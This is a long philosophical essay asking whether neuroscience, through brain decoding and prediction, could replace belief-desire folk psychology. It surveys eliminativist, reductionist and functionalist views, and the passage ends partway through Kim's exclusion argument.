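# Can neuroscience predict human action well enough to replace folk psychology?

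## What folk psychology is, and what replacing it would take

Folk psychology, which philosophers also call commonsense psychology or belief-desire psychology, is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires, intentions and reasons. If a man looks at the sky and takes an umbrella, his neighbour can easily explain that he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If she had seen the clouds first, she could have predicted that he would take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists moral, legal, educational and clinical practices as relying on it. For example, a court uses folk psychology when it asks whether a driver meant to hit a cyclist.

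Neuroscience, the study of the brain and nervous system, looks for the physical causes of the same acts. When a man lifts an umbrella, his brain drives the nerves that drive his muscles, so a good enough account of his brain might predict the act without mentioning rain or what he wants. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about what would follow if it did. Eliminativists hold that some or all of the mental states that folk psychology names do not exist, and that a mature science will not refer to them. Reductionists hold that those states are real and that neuroscience will explain them. Others expect talk of beliefs and desires to survive whatever neuroscience discovers.

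Folk psychology starts from roughly this rule: a person who wants X and believes that doing Y is the best way to get it will tend to do Y, unless something interferes. The philosopher Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, wrote the rule as a law that quantifies over persons and propositions. If x desires that p, believes that q would lead to p, and can bring q about, then x brings q about, unless x has a conflicting desire or prefers another way to achieve p. If a man carries an umbrella to stay dry, p is "I stay dry" and q is "I carry an umbrella".

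Beliefs and desires are examples of what philosophers call propositional attitudes, mental states whose content can be stated in a sentence. Predictions depend on that content. If a man stops believing "it will rain" and starts believing "it will stay fine", the prediction of what he will do changes too. Churchland compares this with physics. Physical laws use the relations between numbers ascribed to things, such as mass in kilograms, and the laws of folk psychology use the logical relations between propositions ascribed to people. For example, someone who fears that p wants p to be false, and someone is pleased to learn that p if they hoped that p.

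Folk psychology predicts that a man who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella, unless something interferes. He may be late, his umbrella may be broken, or he may think umbrellas look silly. Nobody has ever written down the full list of exceptions, so the law is rough. It still works well enough that Churchland, who wants to get rid of folk psychology, calls ordinary people's success at predicting each other remarkable. His case against folk psychology rests mostly on what it leaves unexplained. Some philosophers deny that prediction is its main purpose at all.

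### Four things that could happen to beliefs and desires

A better theory may keep the things the old theory described or discard them. Light and demons are the usual examples. Physicists came to identify light with electromagnetic radiation, and although people had been wrong about a great deal concerning light, nobody concluded that it didn't exist. But nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit with supernatural powers, so people concluded that there had never been any demons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* credits the philosopher Steven Savitt with naming these two kinds of theory change in 1974. He called a change ontologically conservative when the new theory keeps the old entities and ontologically radical when it discards them. Reducing belief to something in neuroscience would keep it, as physics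 kept light, while eliminating it would mean concluding that there had never been any beliefs, as people did with demons.

How would anyone tell which had happened? One answer comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Collect the platitudes of common sense about a mental state, and together they describe a role: what causes the state, what it does in combination with others, what behaviour it produces. If something in the brain comes close to filling the role, the state exists and that is what it is. If nothing comes close, the word refers to nothing. Suppose neuroscientists found a brain state that dark clouds and weather forecasts tend to produce, that goes away when the sky clears, and that leads to umbrella-carrying in people who also want to stay dry. They would have found the belief that it will rain, whatever they chose to call it. An eliminativist needs the opposite result, a brain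 science that predicts the umbrella from quantities that match no belief or desire, even loosely. (How close is "close" is a judgement, and a good part of the quarrel lives there.)

Revision is a milder outcome than elimination. The word "weed" picks out real plants, but botanists don't use the category because it depends on what gardeners dislike and cuts across natural kinds. Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that "emotion" is similar, since it groups quick automatic reactions such as fear with slower, more thoughtful states such as jealousy, which probably depend on quite different mechanisms. Some philosophers call this a form of eliminativism. William Ramsey objects that weeds exist, and proposes the term "kind dissolution" for cases in which scientists break up a category without denying that it had members. His distinction seems right. If neuroscience split "belief" into five kinds of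 state, scientists might stop using the word, but the man's explanation of why he took his umbrella could still be largely right.

The remaining possibility is coexistence. Functionalists think that "belief" describes an abstract organisation which quite different materials could realise, much as the same program can run on different machines, so that no theory of one material in particular would take its place. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats talk of beliefs as a tool for quick, rough prediction, and its objects as real in about the way that centres of gravity are real. On either view people could have a complete neuroscience and keep both vocabularies. (Dualists also expect the mental vocabulary to stay, on the ground that the mind is not physical.)

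W. V. O. Quine doubted in 1960 that there was a real difference between eliminating mental states and identifying them with bodily states. William Lycan and George Pappas answered in 1972 that one has to choose. Either a mental word refers to nothing, or it refers to a brain state and its user is an ordinary reductionist. If there are no intentions, courts that ask about intent are asking about something that does not exist, but if intentions are brain states, they are asking about something real and may one day get better evidence of it.

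Predictive success alone does not decide among these outcomes. Modern physics predicts far more about light than common sense did, yet physicists still accept that light exists. To replace folk psychology in the eliminativist's sense, neuroscience would have to predict action at least as well as folk psychology does and also contain nothing that plays the part of beliefs and desires. To replace it in daily life, neuroscience would also have to be usable by people without scanners, with only about two seconds to predict what a colleague will say.

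### Predicting an act, explaining it, reading an intention

In psychology, the best model for explaining behaviour may not be the best for predicting it, although philosophers who regard folk psychology as a theory have usually treated explanation and prediction as one skill applied in two directions. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) define explaining behaviour as describing its causes accurately, and predicting it as forecasting behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They point out that the model closest to the true causes is often not the best forecaster. With limited data, a complex, realistic model tends to fit accidents of the sample, and a simpler model that is wrong about the mechanism can forecast better. Del Giudice, in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, warns against reading a model tuned for prediction as an account of causes, since its builders may have biased it on purpose or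 made it too complex to interpret.

This matters for replacing folk psychology because neuroscientists have in recent years turned towards models that predict rather than explain. *The Predictive Turn in Neuroscience* (2022) traces this shift through law, marketing and neuropsychiatry. A statistical model might forecast from a brain scan that a man will take his umbrella, while nobody could say why the model worked. Even if the neighbour's forecasts were less accurate, she would still be the only one able to explain why he took it.

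Reading an intention that a person has already formed is different from predicting what they will choose, but news reports often present it as prediction. Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, asked eight people to choose privately whether to add or subtract two numbers. The volunteers held their choice in mind in a scanner for 2.7 to 10.8 seconds before the numbers appeared. Four possible answers then came up in random positions, so nobody could prepare a particular button press. The researchers' program identified the chosen task in 71% of cases from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead near the midline. That figure is the best result from a search across many small regions, so it is somewhat inflated. The Max Planck Society's press release on the experiment, *Revealing secret intentions in the brain* (2007),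 describes a trained computer that can predict people's decisions.

In one sense the program did predict action, since the volunteers would not do the calculation until seconds later. But they had already decided what to do, and Haynes and colleagues wrote that the trials followed one another too quickly for them to analyse the period before the choice. The experiment also does little to undermine folk psychology, because the program recovered an intention, which is what folk psychology would have cited. If anything, the result slightly supports reductionism.

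### How researchers record and decode the brain

Three families of recording method supply nearly all the evidence, and each has a limitation. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which Haynes and colleagues used, tracks blood oxygen. Active brain tissue uses oxygen, the body sends it more fresh blood than it needs, and the scanner detects the resulting change in the blood's magnetic properties. The method covers the whole brain at a resolution of millimetres, but it is slow. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the response peaks three to six seconds after the neural activity begins. Faster scanners help only to a limited extent, because the delay is in the blood's response.

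Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical fields from the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records its magnetic fields from just outside the head. Both track brain activity to within thousandths of a second. They locate it poorly, because deep and shallow signals overlap by the time they reach the sensors, and different patterns of activity inside the brain can produce identical readings outside it. EEG has a spatial resolution of a few centimetres.

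Intracranial recording avoids this problem by using electrodes inside the skull. Surgeons lay them on the surface of the brain or insert them into the tissue, and fine wires can record single neurons. In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) put the gain in signal quality over scalp EEG at ten to a hundred times. But most of the volunteers are patients with drug-resistant epilepsy, so the recordings come mostly from unhealthy brains. Doctors place the electrodes where they suspect the seizures start, so coverage is patchy and differs from patient to patient.

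Neural decoding means using any of these recordings to make a guess about a person. Researchers take many trials for which they know the answer, such as whether the person added or subtracted, and train a classifier, a program that learns which patterns of activity go with which answer. Then they test it on trials it has not seen. Usually, as *NeuroDecodeR* describes, they split the data into several parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has served as the test.

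Testing out of sample in this way is essential, as an example from Yarkoni and Westfall shows. They consider 50 people and 20 measurements that are unrelated to one another, each only weakly correlated (0.1) with the behaviour of interest. On average, a standard regression appears to explain 45% of the variation in that behaviour, but the same fitted equation explains only 2% in new people. New trials from the same person are also an easier test than new people, and *Prediction complements explanation in understanding the developing brain* reserves the word "prediction" for models applied to people whose data were not used to build them.

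A decoder's accuracy means little until it is compared with the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would achieve. For two equally likely options, that is 50%. Careful researchers measure the chance level by shuffling the labels, so that the recordings no longer match the answers, and training the classifier again. *Learning-associated flexibility of cortical taste coding is impaired in Shank3 knockout mice* reports a test of whether brain activity showed which of two liquids a mouse was tasting, in which a thousand rounds of shuffling gave an average accuracy of 50%, as expected. Individual rounds vary around that average, and guessing gets 30 or more of 50 trials right about one time in ten. An accuracy of 60% is therefore weak evidence that the recording carries any information if it comes from 50 trials, but overwhelming evidence if it comes from 500.

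### How good would "well enough" have to be?

Some information may still be very little. With two equally likely options, complete knowledge of which one a person will take is worth one bit. A predictor that is right with probability p, and errs equally often in both directions, supplies

$$I = p\log_2(2p) + (1-p)\log_2[2(1-p)]$$

bits per choice. (*Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* applies the same formula to each pixel of a picture that a person draws by brain signals.) At 60% the two terms are 0.6 × 0.263 = 0.158 and 0.4 × (−0.322) = −0.129, which leaves about 0.03 bit. At 80% they are 0.542 and −0.264, which leaves about 0.28. So the better predictor has three times the margin over chance and nearly ten times the information, because near the chance level information grows roughly with the square of the margin. The 71% of Haynes and colleagues comes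 to 0.13 bit. A headline figure of 60% sounds like more than half of the way to knowing, and it is about 3% of the way.

But accuracy is only part of what matters. A claim that neuroscience predicts action well enough to compete with folk psychology must face four tests.

The horizon is how far ahead a prediction comes, and it depends on whether we count back from the action or from the decision. Haynes and colleagues predicted the calculation up to ten seconds before people did it, but not before they had decided which one to do. For choices that people have not yet reported making, *Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum* summarizes the results available in 2013 as a horizon of roughly a second with EEG or single neurons, and several seconds with fMRI at about 60% accuracy. People using folk psychology routinely predict actions days ahead, for example that a woman who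 has bought a ticket for Friday's train will probably be on it.

Fineness is how specific the predicted act is. A choice between a left and a right button is coarse, and most scanner experiments offer choices like this, partly because people cannot move much inside the machine. In *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*, volunteers chose among meaningful actions in situations that made sense of them, but they still had to imagine the situation and press a button. Fineness also depends on how the act is described, not only on the number of options. The same raised hand can be a vote, a bid at an auction or a greeting, and a forecast that the hand will go up does not specify which.

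A method is general if it works for other people and in other situations. A classifier trained on one volunteer's scans may be useless on the next volunteer's. Most of the early choice experiments also had people raise a left or right hand for no reason and with no consequences, which is an unrepresentative sample of human action. People can apply folk psychology, with varying success, to strangers and to situations nobody has met before.

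The last test is gain, meaning what the brain data add to what one could learn by asking the person or knowing what they did before. The formula above assumed two equally likely options, but real choices are seldom like that. If the man takes his umbrella on nine wet days out of ten, a neighbour who always predicts "umbrella" on wet days is right 90% of the time, and a brain scanner with 85% accuracy would do worse. Haynes's volunteers could simply have said "adding" if asked. Asking works much less well when a person cannot speak, has a motive to lie, or does not yet know what they will do, and in those cases even a modestly accurate decoder could be very useful.

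## The eliminativist case: folk psychology is a false theory

In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars suggested that people learn about their own and others' beliefs and thoughts by applying a primitive theory of the mind inherited from their culture, rather than simply by looking inward. Sellars thought the theory was correct, but a theory can be false, and within a few years other philosophers were asking whether this one was.

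Quine remarked in 1960 that the bodily states exist anyway and asked why anyone should add mental ones. Paul Feyerabend went further in 1963. He held that people ordinarily think of mental processes as non-physical, so if everything is physical, nobody has mental processes of that kind. In 1965 Richard Rorty defended a "disappearance" theory of sensations, though he wavered between denying that sensations exist and identifying them with brain processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Cornman introduced the term "eliminative materialism" in 1968 in an article about Rorty's view.

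By the 1980s eliminativists had shifted their target from sensations to propositional attitudes. Lycan observes that no one accepts the eliminativist conclusion without qualification, but that the philosophers Paul Churchland, Patricia Churchland and, "in some moods", Stephen Stich have treated it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet. It seems fair to judge it as a bet on what a much more advanced neuroscience will look like.

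### Churchland's argument

Churchland starts from Sellars's idea that the rough laws people use to explain and predict one another amount to a theory. He thinks this explains how anyone knows that other people have minds. A neighbour cannot see a man's belief about rain, but she adopts the hypothesis that he has one because it accounts for what he does. A Martian with a quite different psychology could reason the same way. Introspection does not settle whether beliefs exist, because people describe their inner lives in the terms of the theory they learned. A person's certainty that she has beliefs may therefore be as mistaken as ancient observers' certainty that the sphere of the stars turned every day.

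Churchland then lists things people cannot explain with folk psychology: mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, what sleep is for, how a fielder catches a fly ball on the run, and how the brain gets a three-dimensional scene from two flat images. Learning is his best example. In folk psychology, learning means acquiring and storing beliefs. But a baby must first learn how to form and store beliefs, and it cannot do that by storing beliefs.

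Churchland thinks the history of folk psychology also counts against it. People once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy, but over two or three thousand years they gave up such explanations for everything except people and the higher animals. He thinks we still explain human behaviour in these terms only about as well as Sophocles did. He argues that chemists or astronomers with so many unsolved problems and so little progress would have started to doubt their basic categories.

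Churchland thinks folk psychology does worst on its fit with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience combine into a single account of the human body, which already covers much of sensation and motor control. Nobody has found a place in that account for a mental state that is about something, such as a belief about rain. He compares folk psychology's position to that of alchemy when chemists were working out the elements. He explicitly limits his conclusion to the claim that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

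Some of these steps are weaker than others. Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied in 1985 that a theory can be incomplete without being false. This seems right about the list of failures, since a theory of tides can be good without explaining earthquakes. Churchland himself concedes that the failures show that folk psychology is superficial but do not yet show that it is false. Critics answer the charge of stagnation by arguing that folk psychology has inspired several productive research programmes in scientific psychology. People may also have stopped improving their rules for predicting neighbours because the rules were good enough.

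Folk psychology may not be a theory. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, argue that the phrase is ambiguous. It can mean the platitudes about minds that people would accept, or whatever in their heads lets them predict each other. The second may not be a theory, since perhaps people just imagine themselves in the other person's place. But eliminativists don't need folk psychology to be a theory. Cherubs don't exist, even though nobody's belief in them is part of a quasi-scientific theory. Eliminativists need only show that people have a concept of belief and that nothing in the world comes close to fitting it.

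The remaining argument, that folk psychology fits poorly with science, is the strongest, but a poor fit is not enough to justify eliminating a theory. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* gives the example of classical genetics, which does not reduce to molecular genetics but should not be eliminated for that reason. A replacement must also do the old theory's work better, and a large part of folk psychology's work is predicting what people will do.

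Functionalists also reply that beliefs are abstract states, so nobody should expect to find them in a vocabulary made for neurons. Churchland answers with an analogy to alchemy. Alchemists explained the shine and melting of metals by a spirit they called mercury. Suppose one of them had responded to modern chemistry by saying that being "ensouled by mercury" was only a functional state, the disposition to reflect light, to liquefy when heated and to combine with other matter in the same state. No discovery about atoms could then have refuted alchemy, but it would still have been worthless. The analogy damages functionalists who would defend any folk theory in this way, but it does less damage to those who, like David Lewis, say in advance what would count as finding no beliefs. Alchemists also predicted rather little, and Churchland attributes what control they had to craft knowledge. Folk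 psychology predicts better, as in the forecast about the neighbour's umbrella.

### What might come instead

Churchland sketches three futures and admits that they lack real substance. In the one that bears on prediction, neuroscientists describe a person's state at any moment as a set of solid shapes in an abstract space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how the shapes move and change. They can never specify the shapes exactly, but their approximations give excellent predictions of behaviour, at least in the short term. A sentence that the person would agree to, such as "it will rain", is a one-dimensional projection of such a shape, much as a shadow is a flat projection of a body. It carries enough information about the underlying state for ordinary people to get by, but such sentences play no part in the laws of the new science. Churchland adds that even then everyday talk might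 go on unchanged out of habit.

Churchland also imagines what people might do with such knowledge. They might build a new language on the brain's own way of organising perception, whose strings of symbols would be neither true nor false, and abandon sentences within two generations. Or they might link brains directly. About 200 million fibres connect the two halves of the brain, and Churchland reckons they can carry at least 200 million bits a second, against fewer than 500 for spoken English. People joined by a similar artificial link might understand one another without sentences, as one half of a brain understands the other.

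Churchland concedes more with the shadow comparison than he seems to want to. If "it will rain" is a regular projection of some brain state, then that state is a fairly good candidate for the belief that it will rain. To avoid this conclusion, he has to say that the features of the state that the sentence leaves out account for most of the state's effects. That may be true, but it is a claim about the brain that would need evidence.

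Patricia Churchland's *Neurophilosophy* (1986) describes a more gradual route. She expects psychology and neuroscience to evolve together, with each correcting the other. Psychologists tell neuroscientists what abilities to look for, and have to redraw their own categories in response to findings about the brain. For example, psychologists used to treat memory as one system. Then they found that amnesic patients such as H.M., whose surgeon had removed tissue from both temporal lobes, could get better at a motor skill with practice while remembering nothing of the practice. Psychologists now distinguish explicit from implicit memory. A process like this could stop anywhere between keeping the concept of belief intact and dropping it.

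Patricia Churchland herself expected little of folk psychology to survive. Beliefs seem to have parts arranged like the words of a sentence, since the belief that the dog chased the cat differs from the belief that the cat chased the dog. She saw nothing resembling a sentence in the brain's firing rates and spreading activity. Dennett replies that this counts against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people think in an inner language, but not against folk psychology. Most people who explain someone's actions by their beliefs have no view about the format in which beliefs are stored.

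### Content, and networks without separate beliefs

Stich's *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) makes a different argument against belief. People sort beliefs by their content, or what the beliefs are about. When the neighbour says that the man believes it will rain, she is in effect comparing him with herself, since she attributes to him the state that she would express with those words. As Stich later explained, the attribution therefore depends on how similar the two people are, including whether their words refer to the same things. This works between neighbours, but suppose a four-year-old says that Grandpa has died and then asks whether he is coming on Sunday. It is not quite right to say either that she believes he has died or that she doesn't, although something definite is going on in her head and will affect what she does. Stich concluded that a science of behaviour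 should classify mental states by the properties that determine their effects, and leave content out.

If Stich was right, folk psychology should predict worst for the people least like the predictor, such as small children and people with severe mental illness, and brain data should help most with them. But he saw that this would not show that beliefs don't exist, since chairs exist even though scientists have no use for the category "chair".

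An argument for the stronger conclusion came seven years later in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's (1990) *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, which begins with what people assume about beliefs and desires. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do either at her office. If she goes, it makes sense to ask which desire made her go, and the answer may be that the e-mail had nothing to do with it. So people assume that beliefs and desires are separate states, each with its own content, and that one can cause an action while another plays no part in it. People also assume that they can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity.

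They then trained a small artificial neural network, a program made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Sixteen input units received a coded sentence such as "dogs have fur", four middle units combined the signals, and one output unit gave a number near 1 for true or near 0 for false. Training adjusted the connections until the network classified all sixteen training sentences correctly. It also classified two new sentences correctly, accepting "cats have legs" and rejecting "cats have scales". In a sense, the network stored the information that dogs have fur, but no one part of it held that fact. The information about all sixteen sentences was spread over the same seventy-odd numbers (the strengths of the connections and a setting for each unit), and each number contributed to many of the answers.

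Next they trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, "fish have eggs". Many of its connection weights differed from the first network's, and nobody could point to a particular change that stored the new fact. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, but they shared no feature of their connections and units that a scientist could use in a scientific law.

If human memory works like this, there is no answer to whether Alice's wish to send e-mail helped cause her to go to the office, and nothing in her head is a belief or a desire as people understand them. Ramsey and colleagues defend only this conditional claim and don't argue that memory does work like this. They also report an objection that seems hard to answer. Henry can remember where his keys are as soon as someone tells him, but their kind of network needs extensive retraining to learn a single fact.

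They also consider whether the network might contain beliefs. Each sentence produces its own pattern of activity in the four middle units, and one could call that pattern the belief. They reply that the pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. They concede, though, that finding a hidden scheme that stores sentences separately would seriously undermine their argument. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) mentions that the philosopher David Chalmers is now trying to interpret networks in terms of propositions. Frances Egan doubts that the eliminativist conclusion would follow even if networks have no such hidden scheme. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* she points out that quantum physics does not vindicate the commonsense picture of middle-sized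 objects either, yet nobody infers that there are no tables.

### Finer-grained causes of action

Eliminativists may have been emphasizing the wrong arguments. Bermúdez (2012), in *Arguing For Eliminativism*, reports that the more he learns of experimental psychology and neuroscience, the less value he sees in the framework of belief and desire, whose concepts hardly appear in either field. But *Eliminating common sense* (Conscious Entities, 2015) explains that he sets aside Churchland's official arguments and develops others from elsewhere in Churchland's writing. He thinks an eliminativist needs to show that the representations that lead to action differ in kind from beliefs, because they pick out features much finer than the words of a belief report can express.

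When the man picks up his umbrella, his hand opens to about the width of the handle, turns to match its angle and grips with about the force that its weight requires. His brain has to register all this, but the beliefs that his neighbour would credit him with, such as "the umbrella is by the door", leave most of it unspecified.

This is a better objection than the complaint about sleep, because it concerns action, which is what folk psychology is for, and because experimenters can test it. It also suggests that brain data should beat folk psychology most easily on the fine detail of movement. But the width of the handle explains how the man picks up the umbrella, not why he takes it. To explain that, it still helps to know that he has seen the forecast. Bermúdez's proposal threatens beliefs only if fine-grained representations also drive such choices.

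### Keeping the members and dropping the category

Some philosophers take a weaker position than elimination. Like Griffiths on emotion, they allow that a folk category may have real members but want scientists to stop using it. Edouard Machery calls this scientific eliminativism, and Elizabeth Irvine and Mark Sprevak call it discourse eliminativism. Machery argues against using "concept" because it covers prototypes (what a typical dog is like), exemplars (particular dogs that one remembers) and theories (ideas about what makes something a dog), which he thinks psychologists would do better to study separately. Other philosophers have argued similarly about pain, consciousness and mental illness. Their position reverses the more familiar one of doubting that something exists but still talking about it because the talk is useful.

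The standard objection is that "memory" and "inference" are mixed categories too, and hardly anyone wants to drop them from psychology. Philosophers of science disagree about how mixed a category can be before scientists should drop it. On the milder view, though, a decoder trained to detect emotion in general should do worse than decoders trained on the narrower kinds, because it would be trained to find one pattern where there are several. Researchers could test this.

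### A brain without a decider

The newest argument comes from Thomas James, a cognitive neuroscientist at Indiana University, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* in 2026. James, in *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, rejects four assumptions that he finds in nearly all research on decisions:

- The brain works in separate stages of sensing, thinking and acting.
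- Each stage causes the next, in a line.
- The brain relies on internal representations of the world.
- Decisions are volitional, so that the person's thinking controls the action.

James blames the experiments for much of this. If a volunteer must wait for a picture and then press a button, the data will look as though sensing came first and acting last, whatever the brain is doing. Outside the laboratory, people also act in order to sense. Someone reading a menu makes dozens of eye movements, each a selection among possible places to look, and her trunk muscles keep her upright while she points to a dish, all without deliberation. James also thinks that a central controller that makes decisions is a little person inside the head, whose decisions scientists would then have to explain too.

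His model is a robot that Rolf Pfeifer and Paul Verschure described in 1992. To make a robot follow walls, an engineer would ordinarily give it a map and a rule for following them. Pfeifer and Verschure's robot has only simple reflexes, such as turning towards a target when a sensor detects one, and backing up and turning away after a collision. In an ordinary setting it moves around without following walls. When the experimenters put the targets in small alcoves along the walls, the reflexes together made the robot follow the walls. It then looks as if it has a strategy, but its builders know they did not give it one.

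In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, James says that decisions of course exist and that it is helpful to talk about them. He says the brain "produces behavior that is well described in that way", but denies that it needs a deciding process to do so. This makes him an eliminativist about the mechanism, though his view of the word "decision" is closer to Dennett's.

The robot shows that behaviour can look strategic when nothing inside is following a strategy, but it doesn't settle whether people work the same way. A person can say in advance that she will keep close to the wall, give her reason, and then do it. James's paper also leaves out tasks that require long stretches of reasoning, where folk psychology seems hardest to do without.

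Others who record from the brain support his doubts about separate stages. Cisek and Kalaska (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, had already questioned the division into perceptual, cognitive and motor stages, and Chandrasekaran, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *No Central Executive?*, treat decisions as forming across many brain areas. But these decisions still form in the brain, and reductionists cite as support for their own view the neurons whose firing builds up as evidence for a choice accumulates.

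James also has an argument that needs no experiments. He regards a decision as a non-physical description of what neurons do, much as a centre of gravity is a description of how an object's mass is distributed. Nobody can move an object by moving its centre of gravity, and James argues that a decision likewise cannot move an arm. Neurons cause both the movement and the experience of deciding, and people mistake the experience for the cause of the movement because the two occur together. This argument works only if decisions are non-physical. A reductionist says that the decision is the neural activity, so it causes whatever that activity causes. Temperature similarly sums up the motion of many molecules, and a stove's high temperature can still burn a hand.

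### Does the eliminativist refute himself?

Many critics have thought that the case for eliminativism needs no answer because the view defeats itself. They say that asserting something expresses a belief, so anyone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one belief.

Paul Churchland replies with an analogy from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people held that a vital spirit distinguishes living things from dead ones. A critic might have told someone who denied this that, if he were right, he would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and his words would be meaningless noise. The critic would be assuming the theory in dispute. Paul Churchland thinks that anyone who assumes that assertion requires belief makes the same mistake.

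That answers the simple charge, but eliminativists have yet to say what asserting something consists in, or what makes one claim better supported than another, without mentioning belief. Biologists eventually did explain what being alive consists in without vital spirit. Paul Boghossian argues that the reasons for denying that mental states have content apply equally to sentences, in which case "folk psychology is false" has no content either. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey answer that an eliminativist could reject the view that sentences get their meaning from the conditions under which they are true. The eliminativist would then have to build another theory of meaning, and Devitt and Rey think the difficulty of doing so makes eliminativism implausible, though not incoherent. Their verdict seems right.

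### Stich's second thoughts

One of eliminativism's main defenders has since backed away from it, for a different reason. Eliminativists need a way to tell words that refer to nothing, such as "demon", from words such as "light", which refer to something real that people once described badly. Ramsey and colleagues admitted in 1990 that this is a judgement call. Lycan would say "belief" still refers to something even if large parts of the folk account proved wrong. Ramsey and colleagues objected that by his standard phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, also exists and is really oxygen.

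In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) Stich gave up on finding a principled way to draw this line, and so gave up his argument for eliminativism. Bishop and Stich later extended the complaint to anyone who offers a theory of how words refer, argues that some word does or doesn't refer, and concludes something about what exists. They think the last step is never defended. Others reply that "demon" and "black bile" plainly refer to nothing, whatever the right theory of reference is. That is true, but it helps only with clear cases, and belief may not be one. By 1996 Stich also thought it was still an open question whether a successful science could use categories such as belief.

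### What eliminativists have to predict

An eliminativist has to bet that neuroscientists will never find a brain state that plays the role of expecting rain, however well they come to predict what people do. Researchers could test this by studying people who act differently on the same expectation. The state would have to lead a man who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella, one who dislikes umbrellas to wear a raincoat, and a third to cancel a picnic. If the eliminativist is right, a decoder trained to detect the expectation in one of these situations should fail in the others.

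A failure to find beliefs in the brain today may only mean that scanners are too coarse to detect them. As recordings improve, reductionists expect brain states to match beliefs more closely, while eliminativists expect the match to fail.

Interventions on the brain would test the network argument more directly. If memories are as entangled as the facts in Ramsey and colleagues' networks, nobody could remove Henry's memory of where he left the keys without disturbing much else. A drug or electrode that removed that memory and left the rest largely intact would count heavily against the argument.

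Finally, eliminativists must expect the new science to make better predictions than folk psychology about ordinary conduct, such as who will catch Friday's train, as well as about eye movements and grips. They must also explain why people so often predict their neighbours' actions correctly by reasoning about beliefs that, on the eliminativist view, do not exist.

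## The reductionist case: mental states are kept and explained by the brain

Reductionists explain why people predict their neighbours so well by saying that mental states are brain states. When a man believes it will rain, his belief is a state of his brain that helps to move his arm towards the umbrella, and his neighbour can keep track of that state without knowing what it consists of. Cooks likewise managed heat long before anyone had heard of molecules. In 1959 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart added an argument from simplicity. If science increasingly explains living things as physical and chemical mechanisms, Ockham's razor (the advice not to assume more kinds of thing than one needs) counts against treating the mind as something extra.

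Reductionists still have to explain how a science of neurons could account for a theory that never mentions neurons.

### Deriving one theory from another

The standard answer comes from the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, whose model the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* sets out. One theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's laws. They can rarely follow directly, because the two theories use different terms. For example, a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls when it gets hotter, but temperature is not a term in the mechanics of molecules. Nagel therefore added bridge principles, which link the terms of the two theories. One such principle is that a gas's temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. The law then follows, because the molecules in a hotter gas move faster and so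 hit the walls harder and more often.

A reduction of folk psychology would need bridge principles that connect believing and wanting to brain states. Suppose believing it will rain is being in brain state B, and wanting to stay dry is being in brain state D. If neuroscientists could show that B and D together normally set off the movements of picking up an umbrella, they would have derived a law of folk psychology from facts about the brain. Nagel thought an interesting reduction should also correct and extend the old laws. Neuroscientists might do this by learning when B and D fail to produce the movements, which would identify some of the exceptions to the law that nobody has managed to write down.

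Few reductions in science are this neat, and in 1981 Clifford Hooker proposed a looser model. Scientists build an imitation of the old theory inside the new one, usually with simplifying assumptions, then compare it with the original. If the resemblance is close, the reduction is smooth, and scientists can identify the old entities with something in the new theory. If it is poor, the reduction is bumpy. In the bumpiest cases, scientists drop the old entities altogether, as they dropped phlogiston. The Churchlands and the philosopher John Bickle adopted versions of this model. On this model, reductionists and eliminativists both expect a mature neuroscience to contain some imitation of folk psychology, but they disagree about how close it will be.

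Ronald Endicott objects that the smooth end of this scale only repeats Nagel's account and that the far end is replacement rather than reduction. He is probably right about the labels, but the scale is still useful because different parts of folk psychology could fall at different points on it. For instance, intentions might reduce smoothly and beliefs badly.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Many philosophers think that every mental event happens in the brain but that mental kinds still don't reduce to neural kinds. Jaegwon Kim argued that this comfortable middle position is unstable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

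1. Mental states cause physical movements. The man's wish to stay dry makes his arm move.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Something in the man's brain and nerves is enough to move his arm.
3. Mental states are distinct from physical states.
4. No event has two distinct sufficient causes at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two bullets kill a man at the same instant.
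5. Ordinary actions are not overdetermined.
6. These claims cannot all be true, because the physical cause leaves the wish with nothing to do.

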